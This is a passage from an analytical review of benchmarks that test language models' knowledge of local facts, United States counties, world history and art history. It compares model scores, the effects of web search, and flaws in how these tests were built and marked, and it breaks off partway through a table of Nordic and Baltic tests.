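However, models don't always do better on questions about the country where they were built. Afolabi and colleagues found that two American models scored higher on American statistics than on British ones, by 1 and 7 points, while a third scored 8 points lower. There is probably so much English text about both countries that a developer's location makes little difference.

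Adapting an existing model to a language has less consistent effects. *The Masked Advantage* includes five such models, two for Greek and one each for Polish, Persian and Arabic. All five had a smaller disadvantage on agnostic questions than general models in the same language, and all had a positive LocalGap. KnowledgeGap was higher than in general models for Greek and Polish, but slightly lower for Persian and Arabic. A model can apparently get better at a language without learning much more about the place where people speak it. This also happened when Sainz and colleagues trained a model on translated instructions instead of Basque documents.

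### Facts that models miss in both languages

A positive KnowledgeGap means that a model recalls local facts relatively better in the local language than in English, but it may still recall few of them. For example, a model that correctly answers 10% of the questions about a country's music in English and 20% in the local language would have a clear advantage in the local language but still miss four fifths of the questions.

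Hupkes and Bogoychev's results allow an estimate of how much a change of language can recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 34.4% of local questions correctly in the local language and 28.3% in English. Of the questions it got right in at least one of the two, it got 46% right in both. If *u* is the share it got right in at least one language, then

34.4 + 28.3 = *u* + 0.46*u*,

which gives a *u* of about 43%. So Gemini missed about 57% of the questions in both languages, while asking in English as well would have added only about 9 points to its score in the local language. The estimate is rough, because it uses averages over 30 languages and the marking required an exact match.

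A model that misses a question in both languages may still have learned the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that models have often learned facts they can't produce without reasoning, and none of these comparisons tested whether reasoning would help. But misses in both languages do rule out the simplest version of the argument in *The Masked Advantage*, that better language proficiency would be enough to recover the missing knowledge. Romanou and colleagues call such questions "knowledge-dark" and found them concentrated in particular countries.

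To test one version of the proficiency explanation, Afolabi and colleagues kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English, in case models knew the figures but couldn't express them in those languages. Average accuracy changed by less than two points in every language. Even in English, the best model answered only 29% of the questions about Nigeria correctly, while the three strongest models scored between 66% and 79% on the other two countries.

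Birth rates and survey results are an extreme case, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one survey report. The researchers also asked their best model other questions in English about all 54 African countries, and it scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics but only 26% on statistics. Afri-MCQA, an earlier benchmark of everyday African culture, found that language was the bigger obstacle. Both results can be right, because changing the language helps little when models have learned few of the facts, and language becomes the main obstacle once they have learned most of them.

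The language of a test affects comparisons between domains. Science questions are mostly agnostic, so weak proficiency in the test language lowers the science score too, while local questions may gain from being in the local language. In Romanou and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.9 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources than on agnostic questions when both were in the original language, and 12.2 points lower when both were in English. The gap also grew for the other four models in the table, from 6–11 points in the original language to 13–21 in English. Translating a local exam into English to remove the language barrier can therefore make a model's cultural knowledge look weaker than it is.

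## United States counties: local knowledge without a foreign language

A model could score low on questions about Basque dance because the facts are obscure or because its training data covers little about the region in general. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tests models in English on United States counties, the administrative units below the states. The United States is probably the country with the most coverage in training data, so if models fail these questions, neither a foreign language nor poor coverage of the country can be the reason.

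The benchmark has 14,782 questions on 526 counties in 49 states. The best score was 56.8% on the narrative questions and 15.5% on the numerical ones.

### The questions

Public statistics are the source of 6,120 questions, which cover 34 measures in 180 counties. Half of them ask for a figure, such as a county's median household income, and half compare two counties. Another 4,662 questions come from local news articles from 2020 and 2021, and 4,000 come from discussions in local Reddit groups between January 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI's o3 wrote the news and Reddit questions. One asks when a research program began monitoring Sperry Glacier in Glacier National Park (the answer is 2005).

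Gao and colleagues used a language model for most of the checking, though they describe the questions as validated by expert annotation. They trained GPT-4o-mini on 473 questions that two graduate researchers had labeled, then used it to screen the news and Reddit questions for faults such as having more than one possible answer. Two people then checked a random sample of 500 and largely agreed with the model's judgments.

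Some questions require less local knowledge than they appear to. The glacier question belongs to Missoula County, Montana, where the news report appeared, although the park is well to the north. In the extended version of their paper, Gao and colleagues print the instructions for o3, which include a question about which fungus in bird droppings caused a health concern in Honolulu as a good example. A model could guess the answer from general microbiology.

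The benchmark sorts its questions into seven categories. One of them, "local knowledge", includes history, insider tips and finding one's way around.

| Kind of knowledge | Questions | From statistics | Example of a statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | 3,855 | 42% | Number of historic properties |
| Long-term residence | 2,907 | 43% | Residents in the same home for over five years |
| Community engagement | 2,678 | 40% | Votes cast in the 2020 election |
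| Environment | 1,739 | 31% | Share of cropland fertilized |
| Culture | 1,435 | 50% | Southern Baptists as a share of religious adherents |
| Direct experience of the place | 1,330 | 14% | Share of workers employed in their home county |
| Emotional connection | 838 | 86% | Residents reporting "American" ancestry |

Half of the culture questions are therefore about statistics, and a model could describe a county's customs well without being able to give its percentage of Southern Baptists.

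Each news question is based on an article, so the questions also leave out the places with the least coverage. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Severe Shortage of Local Journalists Across the US*, more than 1,000 counties have nobody reporting local news.

### The scores

GPT-4o-mini graded each narrative answer as correct or incorrect, and its grades matched human judgments on 96% of a sample of 200. A numerical answer had to be within 2% of the official figure. Gao and colleagues count 13 models, but two of these are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro counted a second time with web search.

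| Model | Narrative | Numerical |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.7% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.3% | 6.6% |

LocalBench has no matching set of national questions, so these scores don't measure how much harder county questions are than national ones. For the numerical questions, a rough comparison is Afolabi and colleagues' test of British and American national statistics, where the three strongest models scored 66% to 79%, although those models are newer.

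Missing knowledge is a simpler explanation for the numerical failures than the one Gao and colleagues give, which is that the models' architecture is unsuited to quantitative reasoning about places. Most of these questions need hardly any reasoning. To say how many public libraries a county had in 2022, a model only has to recall the number, which may appear in a single government table, and models are known to have trouble with facts that rare.

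GPT-4o's narrative score is also low partly because its training data ends in October 2023, before any of the Reddit discussions took place, so it can't have learned about events first reported there. It did better on the numerical questions than its score suggests. It answered only 39.8% of them but got as many right as GPT-4.1, which answered them all. It apparently declined mostly questions it would have gotten wrong.

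### History, culture and rural counties

Gao and colleagues report the number of questions for each kind of knowledge and for urban, suburban and rural counties, but not the models' accuracy for each group. Their reported results therefore don't show whether county history is harder for the models than county geography.

A follow-up study, *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026), gives a partial answer based on more than 12,000 questions from similar sources. Models did better on concrete, physical questions than on cognitive and relational ones. The cognitive group in LocalBench's scheme includes history and culture. On questions from news articles, models did better on urban areas than on rural ones. On questions from social media, they did worse on densely populated areas, where the posts contained more slang and more complicated conversations. Whether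 models do worse on rural areas therefore depends on the kind of text the questions come from.

*CARTE* (2026) found a similar pattern in France, again without a foreign language. Models did better on questions about the capital region and the country as a whole than on those about other regions, and the order of the regions was much the same across three model families. History and heritage were among the topics with the worst results, but so were demography, planning and agriculture. Models did best on institutions and government. The results don't divide neatly into humanities and science, and a topic's rank may depend mostly on how much has been published about each region.

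### What web search can show

Web search should help a model that lacks a fact much more than one that reads or reasons badly. A large gain from search is therefore evidence that the model either lacked the fact or couldn't recall it, but it doesn't show which.

The absence of a gain is much harder to interpret, because the fact may not be online, the search may miss it, the model may not use it, or the answer key may be wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also notes that a question is only certain to require search if its answer is absent from a model's training data and present in the search results, which is hard to guarantee for several models at once.

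*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* tested for missing text more directly, by adding to the training data pages that answered factual test questions. Scores rose, so missing text was at least part of the problem on those questions.

Gao and colleagues report that search improved Gemini's narrative accuracy by 13.6% and lowered that of the "GPT-series" by 11.4%. Both figures are percentage points. The first is the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search (56.8%) and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it (43.2%). Search raised Pro's own score by only 4.3 points, from 52.5%. The reported gain of 5.3 points in Gemini's numerical accuracy also compares Pro with Flash; Pro scored 12.8% with and without search. The GPT comparison is sound, but GPT-4.1 is the only GPT model in it.

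### How search can lower a score

With search, GPT-4.1's narrative score fell from 47.0% to 35.6%, so it got wrong at least 24% of the questions it had previously answered correctly (11.4 divided by 47.0). The share is higher if search also corrected some of its earlier mistakes.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) measured both effects in small models. Let *k* be the share of questions a model answers correctly without help, *g* the share of its wrong answers that search corrects, and *h* the share of its right answers that search spoils. Then

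change in score = (1 − *k*)*g* − *kh*.

A model with 7 billion parameters answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without search (*k*). Search corrected 8.0% of its wrong answers (*g*) but spoiled 51.2% of its right ones (*h*), which lowered its score by 3.0 points. Even when the model was given a passage known to contain the answer, 41.6% of its right answers became wrong. Some answers may have been marked wrong only because of their wording, since they had to match the key exactly.

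The formula could explain why search lowered GPT-4.1's narrative score but raised its numerical score from 6.2% to 15.5%. If search corrected 12% of the model's wrong answers and spoiled 38% of its right ones on both kinds of question, the formula would reproduce both changes, because the model had far more right answers to lose on the narrative questions. This is only an illustration, since two unknown rates can often be chosen to fit two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't follow the same pattern, since search raised its narrative score but not its numerical score.

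There are several ways in which search could have spoiled GPT-4.1's answers:

- It may have found a page about the wrong place or year. About thirty American counties have the name Washington, and a search in 2025 for a local program of 2020 may return newer plans.
- It declined to answer 7.1% of the narrative questions after searching. If it would otherwise have got 47% of these right, they account for about 3 of the 11.4 points.
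- The test limited answers to 256 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words. Answers that cite web pages tend to be long, and some may have stopped before reaching the point.

A drop this large is unusual. *Look It Up* (2025) tested four models with built-in search and found that search corrected wrong answers more often than it made correct ones wrong, although many answers stayed wrong.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the problem is more how models use what they find than the quality of the search. Their test can't establish this, because GPT-4.1 and Gemini used different search services, and the researchers didn't retest either model with the right page supplied.

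### Newer models and a better test

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, supplied that page. They tested ten newer models, all using the same search service, on 4,097 questions about government services in the United States, Canada and Australia, such as who qualifies for a child care subsidy. Each question has eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model must choose exactly the right set. With 255 possible sets, a random guess is almost never right.

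Average accuracy with search available was 65.6% on federal questions, 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. The 8.9-point difference between federal and local questions was about twice the largest difference between countries, 4.3 points. Local questions were therefore harder even within rich, English-speaking countries, though Liu and colleagues did not match questions at the three levels for difficulty. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions, compared with 77.3% for the best model, so most of the answers could be found by searching.

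The table shows six of the models. (For four of them, the score without search follows from other figures in the paper.)

| Model | Search off | Search available | Searched on federal questions | Searched on local questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 78.3% | 41.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 55.1% | 68.5% | 19.1% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.5% | 62.4% | 5.0% | 28.4% |
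| Qwen3.6-Plus | 48.9% | 60.2% | 9.0% | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 32.0% | 55.3% | 57.2% | 90.0% |

Search added 10.0 points on average across the ten models. A single search with the question's exact words added less than one point, so letting models write their own queries and search again accounted for much of the benefit. The GPT models, which had lost accuracy with search in LocalBench's test, now gained 12 to 13 points. GPT-5.4 even did slightly better on local questions than on federal ones.

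Gemini 3 Flash lost 4 points with search on, but bad search results can't be the main reason, because it searched on only 13.5% of the questions. On the questions where it didn't search, it scored 62.8%, below its 66.5% on the whole test with search off. If the option to search hadn't affected those answers, the questions it did search on would have to be mainly ones it could already answer about 90% of the time. More likely, having a search tool changed how it answered even when it didn't use the tool.

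Liu and colleagues then turned search off and gave each model the correct page for every question it had missed. Only 2.3% to 4.8% of the errors remained, depending on the model, so the models could nearly always use the page to answer correctly. In the original attempts, the model hadn't searched in 34.5% of the errors, had searched without finding the page in 37.6%, and had found the page but still answered incorrectly in about a quarter.

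They conclude that most failures come from retrieval and not from gaps in the models' knowledge. I think this is a false choice, because a model that answers from memory and gets the question wrong has failed to recall the fact, whether or not it should have searched. In most of these errors, the model both failed to recall the fact and failed to find it. The experiment does rule out an inability to understand the question or the page as the cause of nearly all of them.

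Web search helps less where there is little information online. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighborhoods of five American cities. On average, 31.1% of the suggestions matched no real local restaurant in the study's database, and the share was higher in neighborhoods with fewer visitors and fewer online reviews. Web search significantly lowered the share for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in only two of the five cities. As one would expect, the models almost never invented restaurants when they had to choose from a list of real ones.

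The same may apply to culture. In *MSQA*, search added 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.2 and ByteDance's Doubao-2.0-lite but nothing for DeepSeek-V3.2, partly because the local sources were hard to find. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) found that search improved scores on multiple-choice questions about the customs and institutions of different countries. But it also increased the risk of stereotyped judgments, and human evaluators saw no greater familiarity with those cultures in the models' open-ended answers.

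## Expert history and art history: recall, judgement and disputed answers

Facts about Basque dances or Montana counties are hard for language models partly because few people have written about them. Historians have written far more about Rome and ancient Egypt, but an expert's question about either may depend on a minor detail or on how to interpret limited evidence. If models fail these questions too, a low humanities score may mean that the test's questions are specialized rather than local.

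### From a databank to an exam

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tests seven models on about 36,000 questions about more than 600 past societies. The questions come from Seshat, a databank for comparing societies across the world, mostly between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. Each record covers one feature, such as writing or shields, in one society over one span of years. Research assistants, supervised by established scholars, read the literature and choose one of four values. "Present" means that evidence shows the feature existed, and "absent" means that evidence shows it did not. "Inferred present" and "inferred absent" mean that direct evidence is sparse or missing but indirect evidence points one way.

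Hauser and colleagues made an exam by turning each record into a question with the four values as options. The models saw four solved examples from different topics, which showed how the values work, and wrote a short summary of the evidence before answering.

| Feature | Society | Answer | Reason in the databank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings for knowledge or information | Fatimid Caliphate, 909–1171 CE | Present | The Hall of Wisdom, built in 1005, had a library |
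| Battle axes | Magadha, India, 450–605 CE | Inferred present | A seventh-century account describes them in a later Indian army |
| Spear-throwers | Yemen, 1200–801 BCE | Inferred absent | Rock art of warriors does not appear to show them |
| War dogs | Basin of Mexico, 6000–2001 BCE | Absent | A historian lists them among the things the Spanish introduced |

Questions with inferred answers test judgment about evidence. A model can answer that Magadha's soldiers probably carried battle axes and still get the question wrong if it doesn't identify the evidence as coming from a later army.

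The difference between "absent" and "inferred absent" can be small. The databank codes a risk of death in the rituals of the Akkadian Empire as "absent" because a detailed source doesn't mention one. It codes fasting in the rituals of Tokugawa Japan as "inferred absent", largely because the sources don't mention it. Both are arguments from silence, and a well-informed historian could reasonably have chosen the other label in either case.

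Experts had reviewed about 14,000 of the records, and Hauser and colleagues expect review to change fewer than 5% of the rest. Reviewers see the assistant's answer and its reasons, so they may accept a label they would not have chosen unprompted. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that experts would answer 95% of the questions correctly.

### What the models got wrong

"Present" is the correct answer to 47% of the questions, so a model could score 47% by choosing it every time. Hauser and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which gives the four answers equal weight:

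balanced accuracy = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄)/4,

where each *r* is the share of questions with a particular correct answer that the model got right. A model that always chose "present" would get all of those questions right and none of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. The table adds each model's plain accuracy from Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, an entry in a public database of test results.

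| Model | Balanced accuracy, four options | Balanced accuracy, two options | Plain accuracy, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 63.2% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.8% | 62.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.5% | 62.6% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.0% | 60.2% | 48.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 57.9% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 57.6% | 38.9% |
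| Always "present" | 25.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, at 46.0%. It had scored 95.8% on MMLU's high-school world history questions. The drop is large given that both tests have four options per question, but the subject matter and style of question changed along with the level.

Weighing evidence was not the only difficulty. Suppose a historian knew whether every feature had existed but could not tell direct evidence from indirect evidence and guessed between the two. That historian would score about 50% with four options and 100% with two, "present" and "absent". The models scored only 58% to 63% with two, so they were often wrong about whether the feature had existed at all. (This assumes that "inferred present" counted as "present" in the two-option scores. If it counted as an error, more of the trouble would lie in judging evidence.)

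Inconsistent instructions may have lowered the models' scores. As the paper prints them, the general instructions assign B to "absent", C to "inferred present" and D to "inferred absent", but the questions assign B to "inferred present", C to "inferred absent" and D to "absent". The solved examples use the same letters as the questions, so most models probably did too. A model that used the letters in the general instructions would have lost marks even when it chose the right category.

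Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of experts, but they tested no experts. Without human scores, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from missing knowledge and how much from the databank's own conventions. The test also has no science questions, and a similar databank of specialist chemistry might have lowered the models' scores just as much.

### Places and periods

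GPT-4 Turbo scored highest on Latin America (49.2%) and lowest on Oceania (38.0%). It scored lower on Europe (44.4%) than on five of the other seven regions. Europe should be one of the easiest regions if models did badly because little text exists about a place. The 11-point spread between regions is also small compared with the 19.5-point gap between the same model's scores on Basque and world trivia in English.

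Scores vary widely between the smaller areas that make up these averages. "Europe" includes the Lena River Valley in Siberia, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 29.5%, as well as the Paris Basin, where it scored 48.5%. It scored 42.2% on Latium, the area around Rome, 12 points below its score on Susiana in southwestern Iran. Far more people have written about Rome than about Susiana, so the amount of text cannot be the main reason for that difference. A lack of text may still contribute to very low scores elsewhere, such as the model's 25.2% on the Ghanaian coast, which is no better than chance.

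The models scored higher on early periods than on recent ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% on questions about 8000 to 6000 BCE but only 38.7% on those about 1500 to 2000 CE, and the average for all seven models fell from 45.1% to 35.7%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models perform well on the limited information available about early societies and less well on the complexity of later ones.

A more specific explanation is that a model can infer many of the answers about early periods. In one solved example, the question is whether a society of 7800 to 7200 BCE had written fiction. A model can answer "absent" without any knowledge of that society, because nobody had writing yet. By 1500 CE, a society could have had almost any feature on the list, so the model needs knowledge of that particular society. This may also help explain the high score on Susiana, since some of its questions concern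 societies from around 5000 BCE.

Scores for the earliest periods are less reliable. The oldest period, 10,000 to 8000 BCE, has only 34 questions, and three models scored exactly 33.3% on it. A model that always gives the same answer would get this score if only three of the four answers occur in that period, so the expected score from guessing there is probably a third instead of a quarter.

Scores also varied by subject. The seven models averaged 43.4% on social complexity, which includes administration and writing, and 41.2% on warfare, but 36.0% on religion and ideology. Beliefs leave fewer direct traces than buildings and weapons, and the questions about them are vaguer, such as whether a society's ideological thought distinguished men from women.

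### Later tests of specialist history

These scores are from 2024 models. The Complexity Science Hub, where Hauser works, announced plans to test newer models such as OpenAI's o3, but Stanford's database still lists only the original seven. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a 2026 survey, found that researchers had not systematically compared reasoning models with other models on historical tasks. Current models may well score higher than 46%, since scores on most other tests from 2024 have risen sharply.

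Newer history tests differ too much from Seshat's to fill that gap, though they help to separate recall from judgment. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) uses material connected with China's imperial examinations and compares models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students. In this comparison, the best models were weaker at recalling exact facts than at judgment. They were competitive in historical reasoning and in writing policy essays, but far behind historians with reference books in explaining terms and answering factual questions.

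The historians had an advantage on factual questions because they could look up the facts. An essay can also earn marks in many ways, whereas a term usually has one correct explanation. The paper's broader conclusion is less favorable to the models, which it describes as still struggling with the complex reasoning that expert analysis requires.

Models can struggle to read the sources before they need to recall or judge anything. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* introduced HistBench, whose questions involve 29 ancient and modern languages. GPT-4o answered 18.6% of them correctly and DeepSeek-R1 15.0%. A system that gave GPT-4o tools for reading text in images, translating, and searching archives reached 28.5%. Because the underlying model was the same, the 10-point gain came from better access to the material rather than greater knowledge of history.

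*Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) includes a human comparison, which Seshat's questions lack. It tests models on open-ended tasks from Poland's school-leaving history exam and compares their results with the distribution of human results.

### Art history in seven formats

Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026) avoided expert-level questions in their benchmark, *EduArt*, because specialists often disagree about matters such as who painted a work. They used school questions instead, since teachers and exam boards have agreed on the answers. The benchmark has 668 questions in Italian on Renaissance painting, from a textbook publisher's exercises for secondary schools, and 203 in English from Advanced Placement Art History, a college-level exam that American high-school students take. About half of the questions have a picture.

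All the English questions are multiple-choice with one correct answer, but the Italian ones come in seven formats. The table shows the average result for 12 models on six of these formats.

| Format | Questions | What earns marks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one option | 370 | The exact option | 84% |
| Choose several options | 117 | F1 over the chosen options | 73% |
| Put given words in the right places | 108 | Share of words in the right place | 71% |
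| Fill blanks freely | 75 | Share of blanks, allowing near matches in spelling | 57% |
| Fill blanks from a list of words | 69 | Share of blanks, with exact wording | 55% |
| Find the wrong words in a text | 49 | F1 over the chosen words | 23% |

The seventh format, sets of true-or-false statements, did little to separate strong models from weak ones.

The best models answer nearly all multiple-choice art history questions correctly. The top five scored between 94.3% and 96.5% on questions with a single correct option, and 37 of these questions were answered correctly by all 12 models. Renaissance painting is as specific to Italy as Kandyan murals are to Sri Lanka, but it has a large literature in many languages, as Buddhism and Islam do.

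Averaged over all seven formats, the same five models ranged from 64.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 82.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on questions with one correct option but 23.9% on open-ended fill-in-the-blank questions. On the task of finding wrong words, Sonnet scored 6.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8%.

Spinaci and colleagues conclude that having art-historical knowledge and being able to use it are distinct capabilities. A list of options can help a model recognize an answer it could not have produced, but several of the results suggest that models also lost marks for reasons that had little to do with art history.

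The average score for filling blanks was slightly lower with a list of words than without one, even though a list should make the task easier because the model only has to recognize each answer. The marking may explain this, since answers from the list had to match the key exactly, while free answers could differ slightly in spelling. Opus's 23.9% is also less than half of the 12-model average for free answers, and that group includes much weaker models. Opus recognizes nearly every correct option, so weaker knowledge of Renaissance painting is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

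In a second run, every model had to justify its answer in two to four sentences. On questions with a list of words, this requirement raised one model's score by 40.9 points and lowered another's by 35.0. Writing a few sentences can help a model recall a fact, but it is unlikely to add or remove that much knowledge of painting. More likely, it changed how the models filled in the answer form. On questions with one correct option, where the form is simple, the average change was less than one point.

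So failed recall probably explains some of the failures on blanks, and trouble with the format probably explains many of the others. Reading the individual wrong answers would show how many failures each caused, because a wrong painter's name means Opus failed to recall the right one, while the right name in the wrong field means it had trouble with the format.

EduArt reveals much less about interpretation. Spinaci and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effect of pictures from those of question format, language and the model tested. A picture multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.765, which would lower a 90% chance on a text-only question to about 87%. The drop is small, but many questions with pictures may be answerable from the text alone. None of the formats requires a model to argue for a reading of a painting, which is what art historians usually mean by interpretation.

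### Can a correct date be culturally biased?

Tests of factual recall usually avoid disputed answers by asking only about facts that seem settled. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, requires each question to have "a single, indisputable answer". Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, argue that this rule is a cultural choice because it favors written knowledge that people can check in an archive.

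They scored every question from 0 to 2 on six possible faults, so that a higher total means a more culturally narrow question. The faults are:

- a Western point of reference
- dependence on English-language archives
- insistence on one answer
- a focus on individuals
- neglect of the Global South, or a colonial view of it
- the exclusion of oral knowledge

The average was 1.78 out of a possible 12.

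| Topic | Questions | Average score | Average without the archive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 676 | 2.03 | 1.03 |
| Science and technology | 833 | 1.93 | 0.93 |
| Art | 524 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| History | 157 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Music | 329 | 1.63 | 0.63 |
| Video games | 134 | 1.28 | 0.28 |

The last column shows each average minus 1, because every question scored 1 for dependence on English-language archives. More than half of the questions had no other fault.

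The difference of 0.13 that makes science appear more culture-bound than history has a standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily be chance. Topic explains only 3.4% of the variation in scores, while the kind of answer explains 12.2%. Questions about dates average 2.30 and those about places 1.37, so a topic with many date questions will tend to score worse whatever its subject.

A program rated all 4,326 questions using simple rules, and two people, an author and a volunteer research assistant, independently rated only 52 of them. After discussing their disagreements, they agreed closely on whether a question required a single answer (an alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). They agreed much less on Western points of reference (0.44), and their agreement was worse than chance on individualism (−0.24) and the Global South (−0.40). When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra applied the written criteria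 to the same 52 questions, its ratings matched the program's on only 25% of them for oral knowledge and 37% for Western points of reference.

The program's results also conflict with the definitions. SimpleQA requires every question to have a single answer, but the program marked only 24% of them as having this fault. Its rules probably responded to particular wordings, such as a request for a year. Zahra and colleagues also write that every question requires checking in English-language archives, but each question received a score of 1, which means that alternatives exist.

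For comparison, they wrote 50 questions on subjects such as oral traditions and community knowledge. These averaged 0.64, 1.14 points lower than SimpleQA. The decision to give every SimpleQA question a fixed archive score of 1 and every new question a score of 0 accounts for 1.00 of those 1.14 points.

The argument behind the scores could still be right. One SimpleQA question is about when the Colombian municipality of Sonsón was founded. The answer key relies on an official record that goes back to Spanish colonial administration, but people may have histories of the place that begin much earlier. Zahra and colleagues add that communities use different calendars, including the Hijri, Ethiopian and Mayan.

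Still, a date can be right whichever calendar it is given in, since anyone can convert between calendars. One of the worst-scoring questions, with 7 points, asks when Fazal Ilahi Chaudhry became speaker of Pakistan's National Assembly. A Pakistani historian has as much reason as an American one to accept the parliamentary record. Under this rubric, adding more questions about Pakistani politicians could make a benchmark look more culturally narrow, though it seems they should make it look broader.

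Some answer keys are open to dispute because the question can be read in more than one way. "Founded" could refer to the first settlement, a colonial charter or the creation of the present municipality. Even historians from the same country can disagree about which of these matters, so the dispute isn't necessarily between cultures. Naming the event in the question would avoid the problem, as would accepting more than one answer. Seshat's coders face a similar choice when the sources don't mention a custom, because they must decide whether to code it as "absent" or only "inferred absent".

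The cultural argument is much stronger when applied to which facts a benchmark includes. Of SimpleQA's 128 questions about Colombia, 117 ask for the founding dates of municipalities, and Zahra and colleagues trace these questions to a single contributor. Only 234 other questions, or 5.4% of the benchmark, concern the Global South. Even if all the founding dates are correct, a high score on them would give almost no information about a model's knowledge of Colombian music, literature or politics.

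### Humanities scores on current leaderboards

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a newer test of factual recall, also uses only questions with one short answer. A program wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources across six domains, including the humanities and social sciences. The program revised or removed ambiguous questions, and the researchers used leading models' results to make sure the rest were hard. The humanities questions therefore test recall of details such as names and dates and largely avoid matters on which scholars disagree.

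The main score penalizes wrong answers but not refusals to answer:

score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/*n*,

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the total number of questions. Partly correct answers and refusals count only towards *n*. Another language model does the grading, but the short answers leave it less room for leniency than the essays in the Brazilian exams.

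When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score, 4.8, and was one of only three models to score above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported that Claude also led in the humanities and social sciences, while xAI's Grok 4 led in science, engineering and mathematics.

Scores have since risen a great deal, even though a revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon the highest overall score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable answered the most questions correctly, 68%, so its score implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right, which, combined with its score, implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Gemini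 scored higher than Fable, despite getting fewer questions right, because it declined to answer more often.

These figures cover all six domains. The chart of results by domain rescales the scores within each domain, so the best model always appears at the top of the scale and the worst at the bottom. A top score of 60 in science and a top score of 20 in the humanities would appear in the same shade of green. The chart can show which model did best in the humanities, but not whether models do worse there than in science. Even the original scores would be a poor basis for that comparison, because the selection of hard questions may have been stricter in one domain than in another.

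Artificial Analysis' *Humanities Index* is an equally weighted average of four benchmarks, but only one of them, the humanities and social sciences part of AA-Omniscience, tests knowledge of subjects such as history, literature and religion. The others test professional tasks from 44 occupations, reasoning over long documents, and customer support for a telecommunications company. A model can therefore raise its score by getting better at customer support, without learning any history. Claude Fable 5 leads the published results with 53 out of 100.

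## Nordic and Baltic tests: whether translated MMLU predicts local knowledge

A Danish school that wants to know how well a model knows Danish history and institutions will rarely find a score for that. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 averaged 93.2% on Global-MMLU, 90.5% on INCLUDE (exam questions in 44 languages) and 92.9% on MILU (ten Indian languages and English). Global-MMLU uses translated MMLU questions, few of which are about Denmark, so the score helps the school only if models that do well on those questions also do well on questions about Denmark.

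Most earlier research on translated benchmarks asked whether machine translation is good enough to replace human translation. A few studies compared benchmark scores with people's preferences between models. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which localized benchmarks correlated at 0.68 with human judgments, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for translated ones. But *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports poor correlations for multilingual benchmarks in general, including INCLUDE, whose questions were originally written in each language. People also judge chatbots on more than factual accuracy, so neither result shows whether a translated test predicts local knowledge.

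*Gold vs. Translation* compares native and translated tests directly. The researchers gave 29 models seven native tests in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish. They paired each test with about 2,800 MMLU questions translated by DeepL into the same language.

### The seven native tests

| Native test | Language | Questions | Culturally sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance and licensing exams (Skolprov) | Swedish | 545 | 14.3% |
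| INCLUDE | Estonian | 224 | 16.5% |
| National school exams (Exam-ET) | Estonian | 1,614 | 45.1% |
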